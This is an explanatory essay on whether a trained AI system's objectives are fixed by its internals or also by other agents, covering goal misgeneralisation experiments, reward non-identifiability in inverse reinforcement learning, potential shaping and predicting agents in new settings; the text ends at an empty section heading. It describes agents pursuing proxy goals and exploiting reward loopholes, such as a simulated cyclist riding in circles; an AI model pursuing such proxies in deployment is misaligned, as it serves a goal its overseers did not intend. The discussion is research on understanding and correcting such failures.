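# Whether an AI system's objectives are determinate without other agents

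## What it means for an objective to be determinate

Developers and researchers often describe trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems as having objectives, or goals, such as checkmate for a chess program or a program that runs for a coding assistant. An objective in this sense is what a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about. It is determinate if some fact settles which objective the system has. Researchers disagree about whether such facts exist and, if they do, whether they lie wholly inside the system or include facts about other agents. Those agents might be the overseers who train and correct the system, the users who give it tasks, the other AI systems it works alongside, or an interpreter who tries to make sense of its behaviour.

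Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse to find the cheese in a maze. Each maze contains one piece of cheese, which is always yellow, and the training program awards a point when the mouse reaches it. After enough mazes, the mouse takes a short route to the cheese almost every time. It might be seeking cheese. It might be seeking yellow things, in which case it would walk past a white cheese to reach a yellow brick. Or it might be seeking the point, in which case it would ignore the cheese if some other act scored higher. In the training mazes, all of these objectives lead to the same moves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with similar mazes, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line was offered a yellow gem and a red line, and usually went to the gem.

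The question about the cheese arises even if the mouse has no mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, that the temperature be 70 degrees, in a minimal sense that avoids disputes about machine minds. The mouse only needs to have a goal in this sense for the question to arise.

### Weights, activations and reward

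Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as adjusting the weights so that the network performs better. When an input arrives, each unit computes a value, called its activation, from the units that feed into it. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next. For the mouse, the input is a picture of the maze. For a language model, it is a prompt, which contains the user's text and any instructions from the company running the system.

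Chalmers matches this division to the one in human psychology between standing attitudes and active thoughts. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, a standing attitude like this would be in the weights, while a currently active thought would be in the activations. A network might likewise have a standing objective, or it might adopt one for the length of a conversation in response to a prompt.

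A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions given what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what the system does and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule is called the reward function, which Langosco and colleagues write as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the present situation, the action and the situation that follows. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reaching the goal object adds 1 to the score and every other move subtracts 0.1, so a route of n moves scores 1 − 0.1(n − 1): 0.6 for five moves, 0.2 for nine. The agent sees only images of the maze, not the score, which affects it only through the changes that training makes to its weights. Assuming that the agent must be pursuing the score because the score trained it would therefore presuppose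 an answer to the question of what its objective is.

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text and other data, then refine it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes outputs they dislike.

### From behaviour to objective

Two copies of a network with the same weights, the same input and, if outputs are chosen by chance, the same random draws will do the same thing. The weights therefore fix the policy. To conclude that they also fix the objective, we need a further premise, that whatever fixes a policy also fixes what the policy is directed at. This premise is easy to miss because people use objectives to explain behaviour, and once the policy is fixed, no behaviour remains to explain.

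A door key's shape determines all the locks it would turn, but not which door it is the key to, because two keys cut to the same pattern can belong to different houses. Similarly, an AI system's objective might be determined by the system alone, or it might also depend on things outside the system.

The maze gives some reason to take the comparison with the door seriously. The network receives coloured pixels and outputs moves, and cheese is mentioned only when somebody describes what is at the end of the route. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that the external environment partly defines a goal. The example illustrates their view better than it supports it, because somebody who disagrees can reply that the mouse is searching for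 something yellow and happens to live where the yellow things are cheese.

A system's internals may settle its objective even when its behaviour does not. Two networks can follow the same policy by different inner computations, and the difference might matter. Chalmers traces this point to a 1970s disagreement between the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain, to solve "for the rest". Chalmers's version for AI starts from the computational facts about a system and adds "relevant environmental facts". Much of the dispute over AI objectives is about whether these environmental facts are needed, and whether they include facts about other agents.

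### Lacking evidence and lacking a fact

If a mouse has only ever met yellow cheese, we cannot tell from a record of its runs whether it seeks cheese or yellow things. The evidence underdetermines the mouse's objective because it fits several objectives, whether or not one of them is the true one. Putting a white cheese and a yellow brick in the next maze may well show which it seeks. Rajcic and Søgaard list many more questions of this sort, such as whether the goal is this particular cheese or any cheese, and whether the mouse would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. An experimenter could answer several of these questions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, although Rajcic and Søgaard present them as a conceptual problem for the very idea of measuring goals.

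Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact settles which of several objectives the system has. The standard illustration is a translation example from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A foreign speaker utters a sentence whenever a rabbit appears. One translator renders it as "There's a rabbit", another as "There are undetached rabbit parts". Both translations are true in the same situations, and asking the speaker does not help because the answer needs translating too. Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is right in such a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, in connection with belief, that he meant more than a shortage of evidence. He meant that nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in what the person does or would do, decides the matter.

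By the same reasoning, a mouse that seeks cheese also seeks undetached cheese parts, and no maze experiment can distinguish the two goals. Probably no one should worry about that example. Indeterminacy would be serious if it extended to differences people care about, such as whether a system aims to help its user or to win the user's approval, and if it remained after every test and every inspection of the network.

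The same objective can be written down in different ways. Doubling every reward in the maze changes the numbers but not the ranking of routes. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the numbers to the wording of a sentence and the preferences they express to its meaning. Two utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how desirable they are) can "mean the same thing" if they order the options alike. An objective can therefore be determinate even though many reward functions describe it equally well, much as a temperature is definite whether it is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

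### Causes and constituents

An objective may depend on other agents causally or constitutively. It depends on them causally if they bring it about that a system has the objective, and constitutively if facts about them are part of what makes it that objective. A blister caused by a hot pan would still be a blister if a kettle had caused it. But damaged skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* takes from Davidson. The sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Similarly, an objective could be a state of a particular network even if something outside the network is part of what makes it that objective.

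In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. This choice counts as goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong objective, only if the designer meant the agent to seek lines. Whether the agent misgeneralised therefore depends by definition on the designer's intention, but it does not follow that without the designer there would be no fact about what the agent was seeking.

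Dependence also differs from indeterminacy. A planet is a planet only because it orbits a star, yet it is definitely a planet. An objective that depended on other agents could be just as definite once those agents were present.

Three claims about a system's objective are easy to confuse: that nobody can tell what it is, that other agents cause the system to have it, and, most radically, that there is no fact about it apart from those agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a case in which the first two hold and the third remains open. Two mice look for the same cheese, and each can smell it and see which way the other goes. If they are competing and mouse *a* turns away from the cheese, mouse *b* has to judge whether *a* is bluffing or has a poor nose. The standard way of calculating what both should do grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so an observer may find the calculation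 hopeless. Each mouse also plainly influences the other. Neither point settles whether "mouse *a* is seeking cheese" is partly a fact about mouse *b*. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a failure to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

### The comparison of duplicates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) sets out Lewis's test for whether a property is intrinsic, meaning that a thing has it on its own account. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but may differ in their extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. Mass is an intrinsic property, while being an uncle or a widow is extrinsic. Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, which need not have changed anything in her.

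Comparing duplicates suits AI well because a developer can copy a file of weights exactly, whereas no one can perfectly duplicate a person. But the duplicates must match in their activations as well as their weights. Two copies of a language model with different prompts have different activations, so if they pursue different things, that is no evidence that their objectives depend on anything outside them. "Internals" here means both the weights and the activations. It excludes the filters, memory stores and web tools that companies build around a model, though someone who counts these as parts of the system will draw the boundary further out.

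With the internals matched, one can vary everything else. One copy of the mouse could run in mazes where the yellow wedges are cheese, and another in mazes where they are soap. This adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, in which a distant planet duplicates Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. People there are molecule-for-molecule copies of people here, and both say "water", but Putnam held that they mean different liquids. One can also vary the history, so that one copy got its weights from training and the other from a freak accident that produced the same numbers. Or one can vary the community, as Tyler Burge did when he imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, and a physical duplicate living among people who use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. Burge concluded that the two have different beliefs.

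If the objective is intrinsic, the copies share it in all of these cases. The comparison makes the question precise, but the answer still depends on judgements about cases, and those judgements vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports that researchers who tested such thought experiments found conflicting intuitions. It also reports the objection that Burge's patient and his duplicate are disposed to behave alike in every situation, and so have the same thoughts.

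### Past and continuing dependence

Other people are clearly involved in making an AI system. In the maze example, someone placed the cheese and decided what would earn a point. For large models, Bengio and colleagues describe workers who clean and label data, people whose preferences supply the feedback in training, and developers who collect users' reactions after release and train the model further. If dependence on others meant only this, every trained system would have it, and there would be little to discuss.

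It matters whether an objective depends on other agents causally or constitutively, and whether that dependence continues. If the people who rated a model's answers had only a causal role in shaping its weights, the objective remains without them once they have finished. A user who keeps sending prompts, or a company that keeps retraining the model, has a continuing causal influence. When that influence stops, the objective may change because the model's internals change or because they no longer receive the same inputs. Constitutive dependence can also be on the past. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a sunburn after sunset. A planet's constitutive dependence on its star is continuing, because without the star it would no longer be a planet, even if nothing in it changed. An objective with this kind of dependence would lapse if the relevant agents disappeared,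 even if every weight and activation stayed in place.

### Five positions

The positions below differ over what, besides a system's internals, has to be given before its objective is settled.

| What fixes the objective | When two systems with the same internals can differ in objective | Kind of argument offered |
|---|---|---|
| Internals alone | Never | Thought experiments about a brain in a vat, cut off from the world but with its thoughts unchanged; the role of inner states in explaining behaviour |
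| Internals and training history | When they acquired those internals by different routes | Teleosemantics: what a state represents depends on what it, or the mechanism behind it, was selected for |
| Internals and physical surroundings | When they deal with different things or substances | Putnam's duplicate planet; the need for a causal link to whatever the objective is about |
| Internals only together with other agents | When their communities or interpreters differ | Burge's patient; the dependence of meaning on shared practice, or on interpretation by others |
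| Nothing | The question has no answer for either system | Rival interpretations that fit every fact equally well, as in Quine's case of the rabbit |

Philosophers developed most of these arguments for human thought and language, and the arguments may not apply to AI unchanged. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends the general view that a system's internal computational state does not alone determine what its states are about, but warns that theories built for people need adapting because AI systems have very different environmental and social connections. Chalmers's view leaves room for both the first row and the third. He holds that every mental state has one content that depends on the surroundings and another, its narrow content, that duplicates share. He thinks the narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes people have in interpreting AI systems.

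Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. It has no row of its own in the table because its place depends on whether an interpreter must actually exist or only be possible, and on what happens when two interpretations tie for best.

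## Why behaviour does not single out one reward function

Watching the mouse run is not enough on its own to determine what it wants. Researchers have shown that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the observer has unlimited data and records all of it correctly. Which of these the observer can rule out depends on what else she can assume or test.

### From reward to policy and back

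Most of the results use a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as the mouse's possible positions), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

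Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards: it starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In each state, the policy's action must do at least as well as taking any other action once and then going back to the policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

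(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. These are linear inequalities, and usually a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. The zero reward always does. If nothing is worth anything, no policy is better than any other, so the one the observer saw is as good as any. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. That produces an answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the agent's own.

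### Potential shaping

The zero reward is easy to dismiss as a technicality. A larger family of alternatives is harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and the new reward function

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

One can assign a number to each state, then add to the reward for each transition the discounted number of the next state minus the number of the current state. This can change every reward in the environment, yet the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to keep the optimal policies the same unless one knows more about the environment.

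Suppose a run goes from state s0 through s1 to a goal, where it ends. R gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and R′ adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(s1) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Under R′, the reward for the step into s1 is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the step to the goal is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The step to the goal is therefore rewarded under R and penalised under R′, but the whole run has the same return under both, since 0.9 × 1 and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) both equal 0.9.

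The same cancellation happens on any route. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters and subtracted when it leaves, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. Routes from the same first state all share the Φ(first state) term, so it cannot affect which route is best, and the other term is zero if the last state's potential is zero.

Now suppose the agent can stop at s1. Under R, going on is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should go on. Under R′, with the rewards unchanged, going on is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 4.5, so the agent should stop. An observer who had watched only the original chain could not tell which the agent would do.

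This does not contradict the theorem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines shaping so that the potential must be zero wherever a run ends, and the new option ends a run at a state with a potential of 5. If stopping is instead a move to a separate final state, the shaping term for that move is 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, and the return from stopping is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, just as under R. This correction uses Φ, and someone who has inferred R′ from behaviour does not know which part of R′ is shaping.

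In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an early experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for riding away on one half of each circle would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the goal on the other.

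Even adding the same amount to every reward can change which behaviour earns the most. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that the addition is harmless only when the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the mazes where reaching the goal adds 1 and every other move subtracts 0.1, suppose each move earns an extra 0.2. The total for the five-move route rises from 0.6 to 1.6 and the total for the nine-move route from 0.2 to 2.0, so the mouse would now do better to take the longer route.

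An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Many methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often and makes large errors less often than small ones. A zero reward would make such an agent choose at random, so it no longer fits the behaviour. Shaped rewards still fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the agent's choices depend only on differences between the actions open to it, so a bonus shared equally by all the actions in a state does not change those choices. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show whether the reward includes such a bonus.

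According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), considering only rewards that attach to states fixes the reward function up to an added constant, provided the environment's transitions are of the right kind. The chain's transitions are not. Each state has only one exit, so 4.5 can be treated as the reward for being in s0 and −4 as the reward for being in s1.

### Separating the planner from the reward

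All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses actions given its reward function, whether perfectly or with a known pattern of errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

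A mouse that always runs straight to the cheese could have a rational planner and a reward function R that favours cheese. It could also have the reward function −R, which makes cheese the worst thing in the maze, and an anti-rational planner that reliably finds the worst policy available. Or it could have a reward of zero and an indifferent planner, which outputs these same moves whatever reward function it receives. All three pairs produce identical behaviour in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner, and they call the result trivial.

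More surprisingly, they claim that preferring simple explanations does not help. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into an indifferent planner, and a zero reward adds almost no length, so that pair is about as simple as any that fits. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes little code, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one. They conjecture that the pair people would accept as a fair account of a human being, biases included, is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones.

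Some of what Armstrong and Mindermann call planners are arguably not planners, because an indifferent planner plans nothing. They can reply that ruling it out requires an assumption that did not come from the observations, which is what they say an observer has to add. For a machine, however, the indifferent pair is more the hypothesis that it has no objective than a rival account of what its objective is. That hypothesis is sometimes true, since a table listing a move for every square would have no objective but would behave just like a mouse that wanted cheese.

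The anti-rational pair is troubling if the aim is to help someone, because a helper who took −R for her real preferences would work against her. It is much less troubling if the aim is to identify what behaviour is directed at. A program that minimises a function does the same thing as one that maximises the negative of that function, and engineers switch freely between the two descriptions. Similarly, the mouse's behaviour is directed at reaching the cheese under both descriptions.

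The argument about simplicity also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and require a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but ordinary languages plausibly meet that requirement, so I would not put much weight on this objection.

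The conjecture about humans is the weakest premise, because the arguments for it are mostly qualitative. One is based on anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a human planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person. These arguments make the conjecture plausible for people, but it may not carry over to AI. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be a search procedure plus a rule that winning is good. The right pair of planner and reward function would then tie with the degenerate pairs on simplicity, so simplicity would still fail to pick it out, though the failure would be milder. The shortest program for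 the indifferent planner would probably also contain the search procedure and the rule about winning, since that is the shortest way to compute the moves. The objective would then be in that planner's code, though not in the reward function paired with it.

In practice, observers usually have a roughly correct model of the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems. Even if the model is correct, several reward functions may fit the agent's behaviour. If the model is wrong, the observer may infer a reward function the agent does not have. For instance, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically.

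### Watching the agent elsewhere

Amin and Singh give the most hopeful reply to the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. They argue that some of it is only a matter of units. The rest arises because behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish all the candidate reward functions, and an experimenter can remove it by watching the same agent in other environments. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes a shortest route to square x. It might value only x, or also value square y somewhat. Watching the agent in more mazes settles the question, and one maze shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

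They also describe a procedure for an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states, by staying in one or switching to the other, and discards the state it rejects each time until only the best remains. She finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the state it is in is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). She can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

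Without this power, a single maze can be badly misleading. Amin and Singh simulated grid mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

The procedure needs an agent that acts optimally in every environment, an observer who sees its whole policy, and a reward function that is defined on states and never changes. The first requirement rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives by assumption, even though an indifferent planner that reproduced the agent's moves in every maze would fit all the results. Requiring a constant reward function matters for AI systems in particular, because a system that pursued different things around different agents would make choices that no single reward function fits, or that one fits only by accident.

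The list of states also limits what the experimenter can learn. She can change the routes between states, but if the only cheese on the list is yellow, no change of route separates a taste for cheese from a taste for yellow. The ambiguity does shrink, however, when she can vary the relevant features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that an inferred reward function will transfer, even if they do not fully identify it.

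### Which ambiguities matter

The exact reward function is often unnecessary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data leave several candidates, and they ask whether the candidates differ in any way that matters for a given use. The data are good enough for that use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer. R and R′ are equally good for finding an optimal policy for the original chain, but they give different answers about whether the agent would stop at s1.

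Reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment can disagree in another. Suppose an action leads to cheese half the time and to a dead end otherwise. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for cheese and 0 for the dead end, so the agent's behaviour in that maze cannot show which is correct. In a maze where the action always leads to the dead end, it is worth 1 under the first assignment and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly may take any average value. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, as they do in many AI systems, so it does not apply to Amin and Singh's state-based rewards.

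One can also accept the ambiguity and choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the data and choose the option whose worst-case loss among them is smallest. Suppose only R and R′ remain, and the agent may stop at s1. Going on loses nothing if R is right, but 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6 if R′ is right. Stopping loses 0.9 if R is right and nothing if R′ is. If the choice is simply between the two, the cautious one is to stop, although R was the reward function the example began with. (Lazzati and Metelli confine rewards to a range from 0 to 1, which prevents a candidate with huge numbers from deciding everything.)

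The remaining worst-case loss, here 0.9, measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose. This is useful to someone who has to act, but it does not show which reward function the agent has. Lazzati and Metelli point out that when the task is to name a reward function, the cautious answer may not fit the data. If the evidence showed that cheese was worth either 0 or 1 to the mouse, the cautious answer would be 0.5, which the evidence rules out.

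### What human preferences leave open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The usual model of these choices assumes that the chance of preferring one run to another rises with the difference in their returns, according to

P(second preferred) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliably the rater notices differences. With β = 1, a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better run, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent.

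How much such choices reveal about the reward function depends on what the raters compare. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters compare every possible fragment of a run, unlimited data determine the rewards of all transitions that can occur. If they compare only complete runs from the start, the data cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by potential shaping. In the chain, R and R′ both give the complete run a return of 0.9. A rater who compared the two steps separately would prefer the second under R, by 1 to 0, and the first under R′, by 4.5 to −4. Similarly, when people judge only a model's finished answers, their judgments do not determine how the value is distributed over the steps that led to those answers.

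A rater who never makes mistakes reveals less about her values than one who sometimes does. Someone who always ranks cheese above bread and bread above nothing might value them at 1, 0.5 and 0, or at 1, 0.9 and 0. Her rankings are the same in both cases, but only in the first would she take a 60 per cent chance of cheese over certain bread. An imperfect rater's mistakes would reveal the difference, because she would rank bread above cheese more often in the second case. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on unlimited repetition, and human raters supply neither.

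Besides, these comparisons constrain a reward function that represents what the raters prefer. Inferring those preferences is a different task from finding out what a model trained on the comparisons pursues.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer might care less about a system's objective than about what the system will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make three assumptions that help this observer: the agent's utility is visible in the data, the agent maximises it, and the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer still does not know the agent's model of how the world works.

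Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 per cent of patients had blood pressure at that level. Bellot, Richens and Everitt construct two models of the disease that match the training data exactly. In one, A cures 20 per cent of the new patients and B cures 80 per cent. In the other, A cures 80 per cent and B cures 40 per cent. The AI might have learned either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

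Behaviour does rule out some possibilities. In this case, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A must be at least

P(this blood pressure and healthy, under B) + P(this blood pressure and unhealthy, under A) − 1,

which comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments swapped shows that the advantage is at most 0.8. Without data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. To be sure that the AI would reject A, the observer would need a lower bound above zero. That was never possible here, because only 40 per cent of the training patients had this blood pressure, so neither probability can exceed 0.4. Observing the agent in more environments can tighten the bounds. If all that anyone knows is that something about the environment will change, however, they tell the observer nothing.

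The bounds get weaker if the AI's objective is also unknown. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates health. The guaranteed minimum for B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two are related, it falls to −1, and Bellot and colleagues conclude that nothing can be inferred about the AI's choice in the new environment.

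*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities for an agent's environment from the agent's choices alone, provided she can give it many different goals and it achieves them with at least a certain degree of success. For an event with a probability of one half, and an agent that performs optimally on goals with up to 51 successive parts, the error is at most 0.1. The result shows what such an agent must have learned, but it takes the agent's goals as given. If the observer knows neither the goals nor the beliefs, a mistaken guess about one can hide a mistaken guess about the other.

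### From underdetermination to indeterminacy

The theorems on reward learning concern particular kinds of data, such as a policy in one environment or a set of comparisons between runs. They typically assume a true reward function and show that others would have produced the same data, so the data underdetermine the reward function. Because the theorems assume a true reward function, they cannot prove that there is none, and they do not show that a trained network has one.

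The argument for indeterminacy needs a further premise, that nothing beyond an agent's actual and possible behaviour determines its objective. If that were true, no fact could decide between Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs, since each fits the agent's entire policy. The mathematics does not support this premise, and an example in their paper counts against it.

Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his behaviour that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and her call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance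 of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program could tell which objective she had, provided that the variable labelled as Bob's behaviour really represents it.

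## Which objective training produces when several fit

Training produces one set of weights, even if several objectives would have earned the same reward. Something besides the reward therefore determines what the system does when those objectives call for different actions. Much of it is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A developer who understood this bias well enough could predict what a system would pursue, but whether there would then be a fact about its objective is a separate question.

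### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

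An agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin, but only through incompetence. To separate this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward function with how probable it is if the agent is following a rule with no aim. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent scores badly in the new levels, it has misgeneralised. The same calculation gives a probability for each reward function the agent might be pursuing, but these probabilities depend partly on how likely the observer judged each one to be beforehand.

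The agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "head for the tall wall", and further experiments favoured the first. Even "go right" was not quite accurate, because the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. The network's actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, also learned different proxies for the coin.

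Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Training needed more variation in a maze where the cheese had always lain in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, but they trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

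An agent can misgeneralise in this way only if training is varied enough to teach it real skills and some proxy tracks the reward in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on inductive bias.

### Crosses, diamonds and the order of training

In experiments, networks have not consistently preferred one kind of feature to another. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89 per cent of the time, which suggests a preference for colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, reports a much larger experiment that found the opposite. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach one of 12 objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They trained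 one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, for 108 agents in total.

Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes.

Training had not rewarded any ranking of these objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. Instead, a simple set of scores predicted most of their choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as the Elo system does for chess players, and the gap between two scores determined how often the agent should choose one object over the other. Scores like these require a kind of consistency. If an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often,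 it should choose A over C six times as often. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the more popular object 89.73 per cent of the time. (This average also covers 190 further agents from training runs that included unrewarded objects.)

Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. But the balance varied with the training goal. An agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red objects. Since the two studies used different networks and pictures, neither shows that neural networks in general prefer shape or colour.

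The agent also kept preferences from earlier goals. After training on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, it still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new one less. For example, training on red crosses after red diamonds mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent never came to value crosses as much as an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences if the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference if they did not.

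### Latent policy gradients

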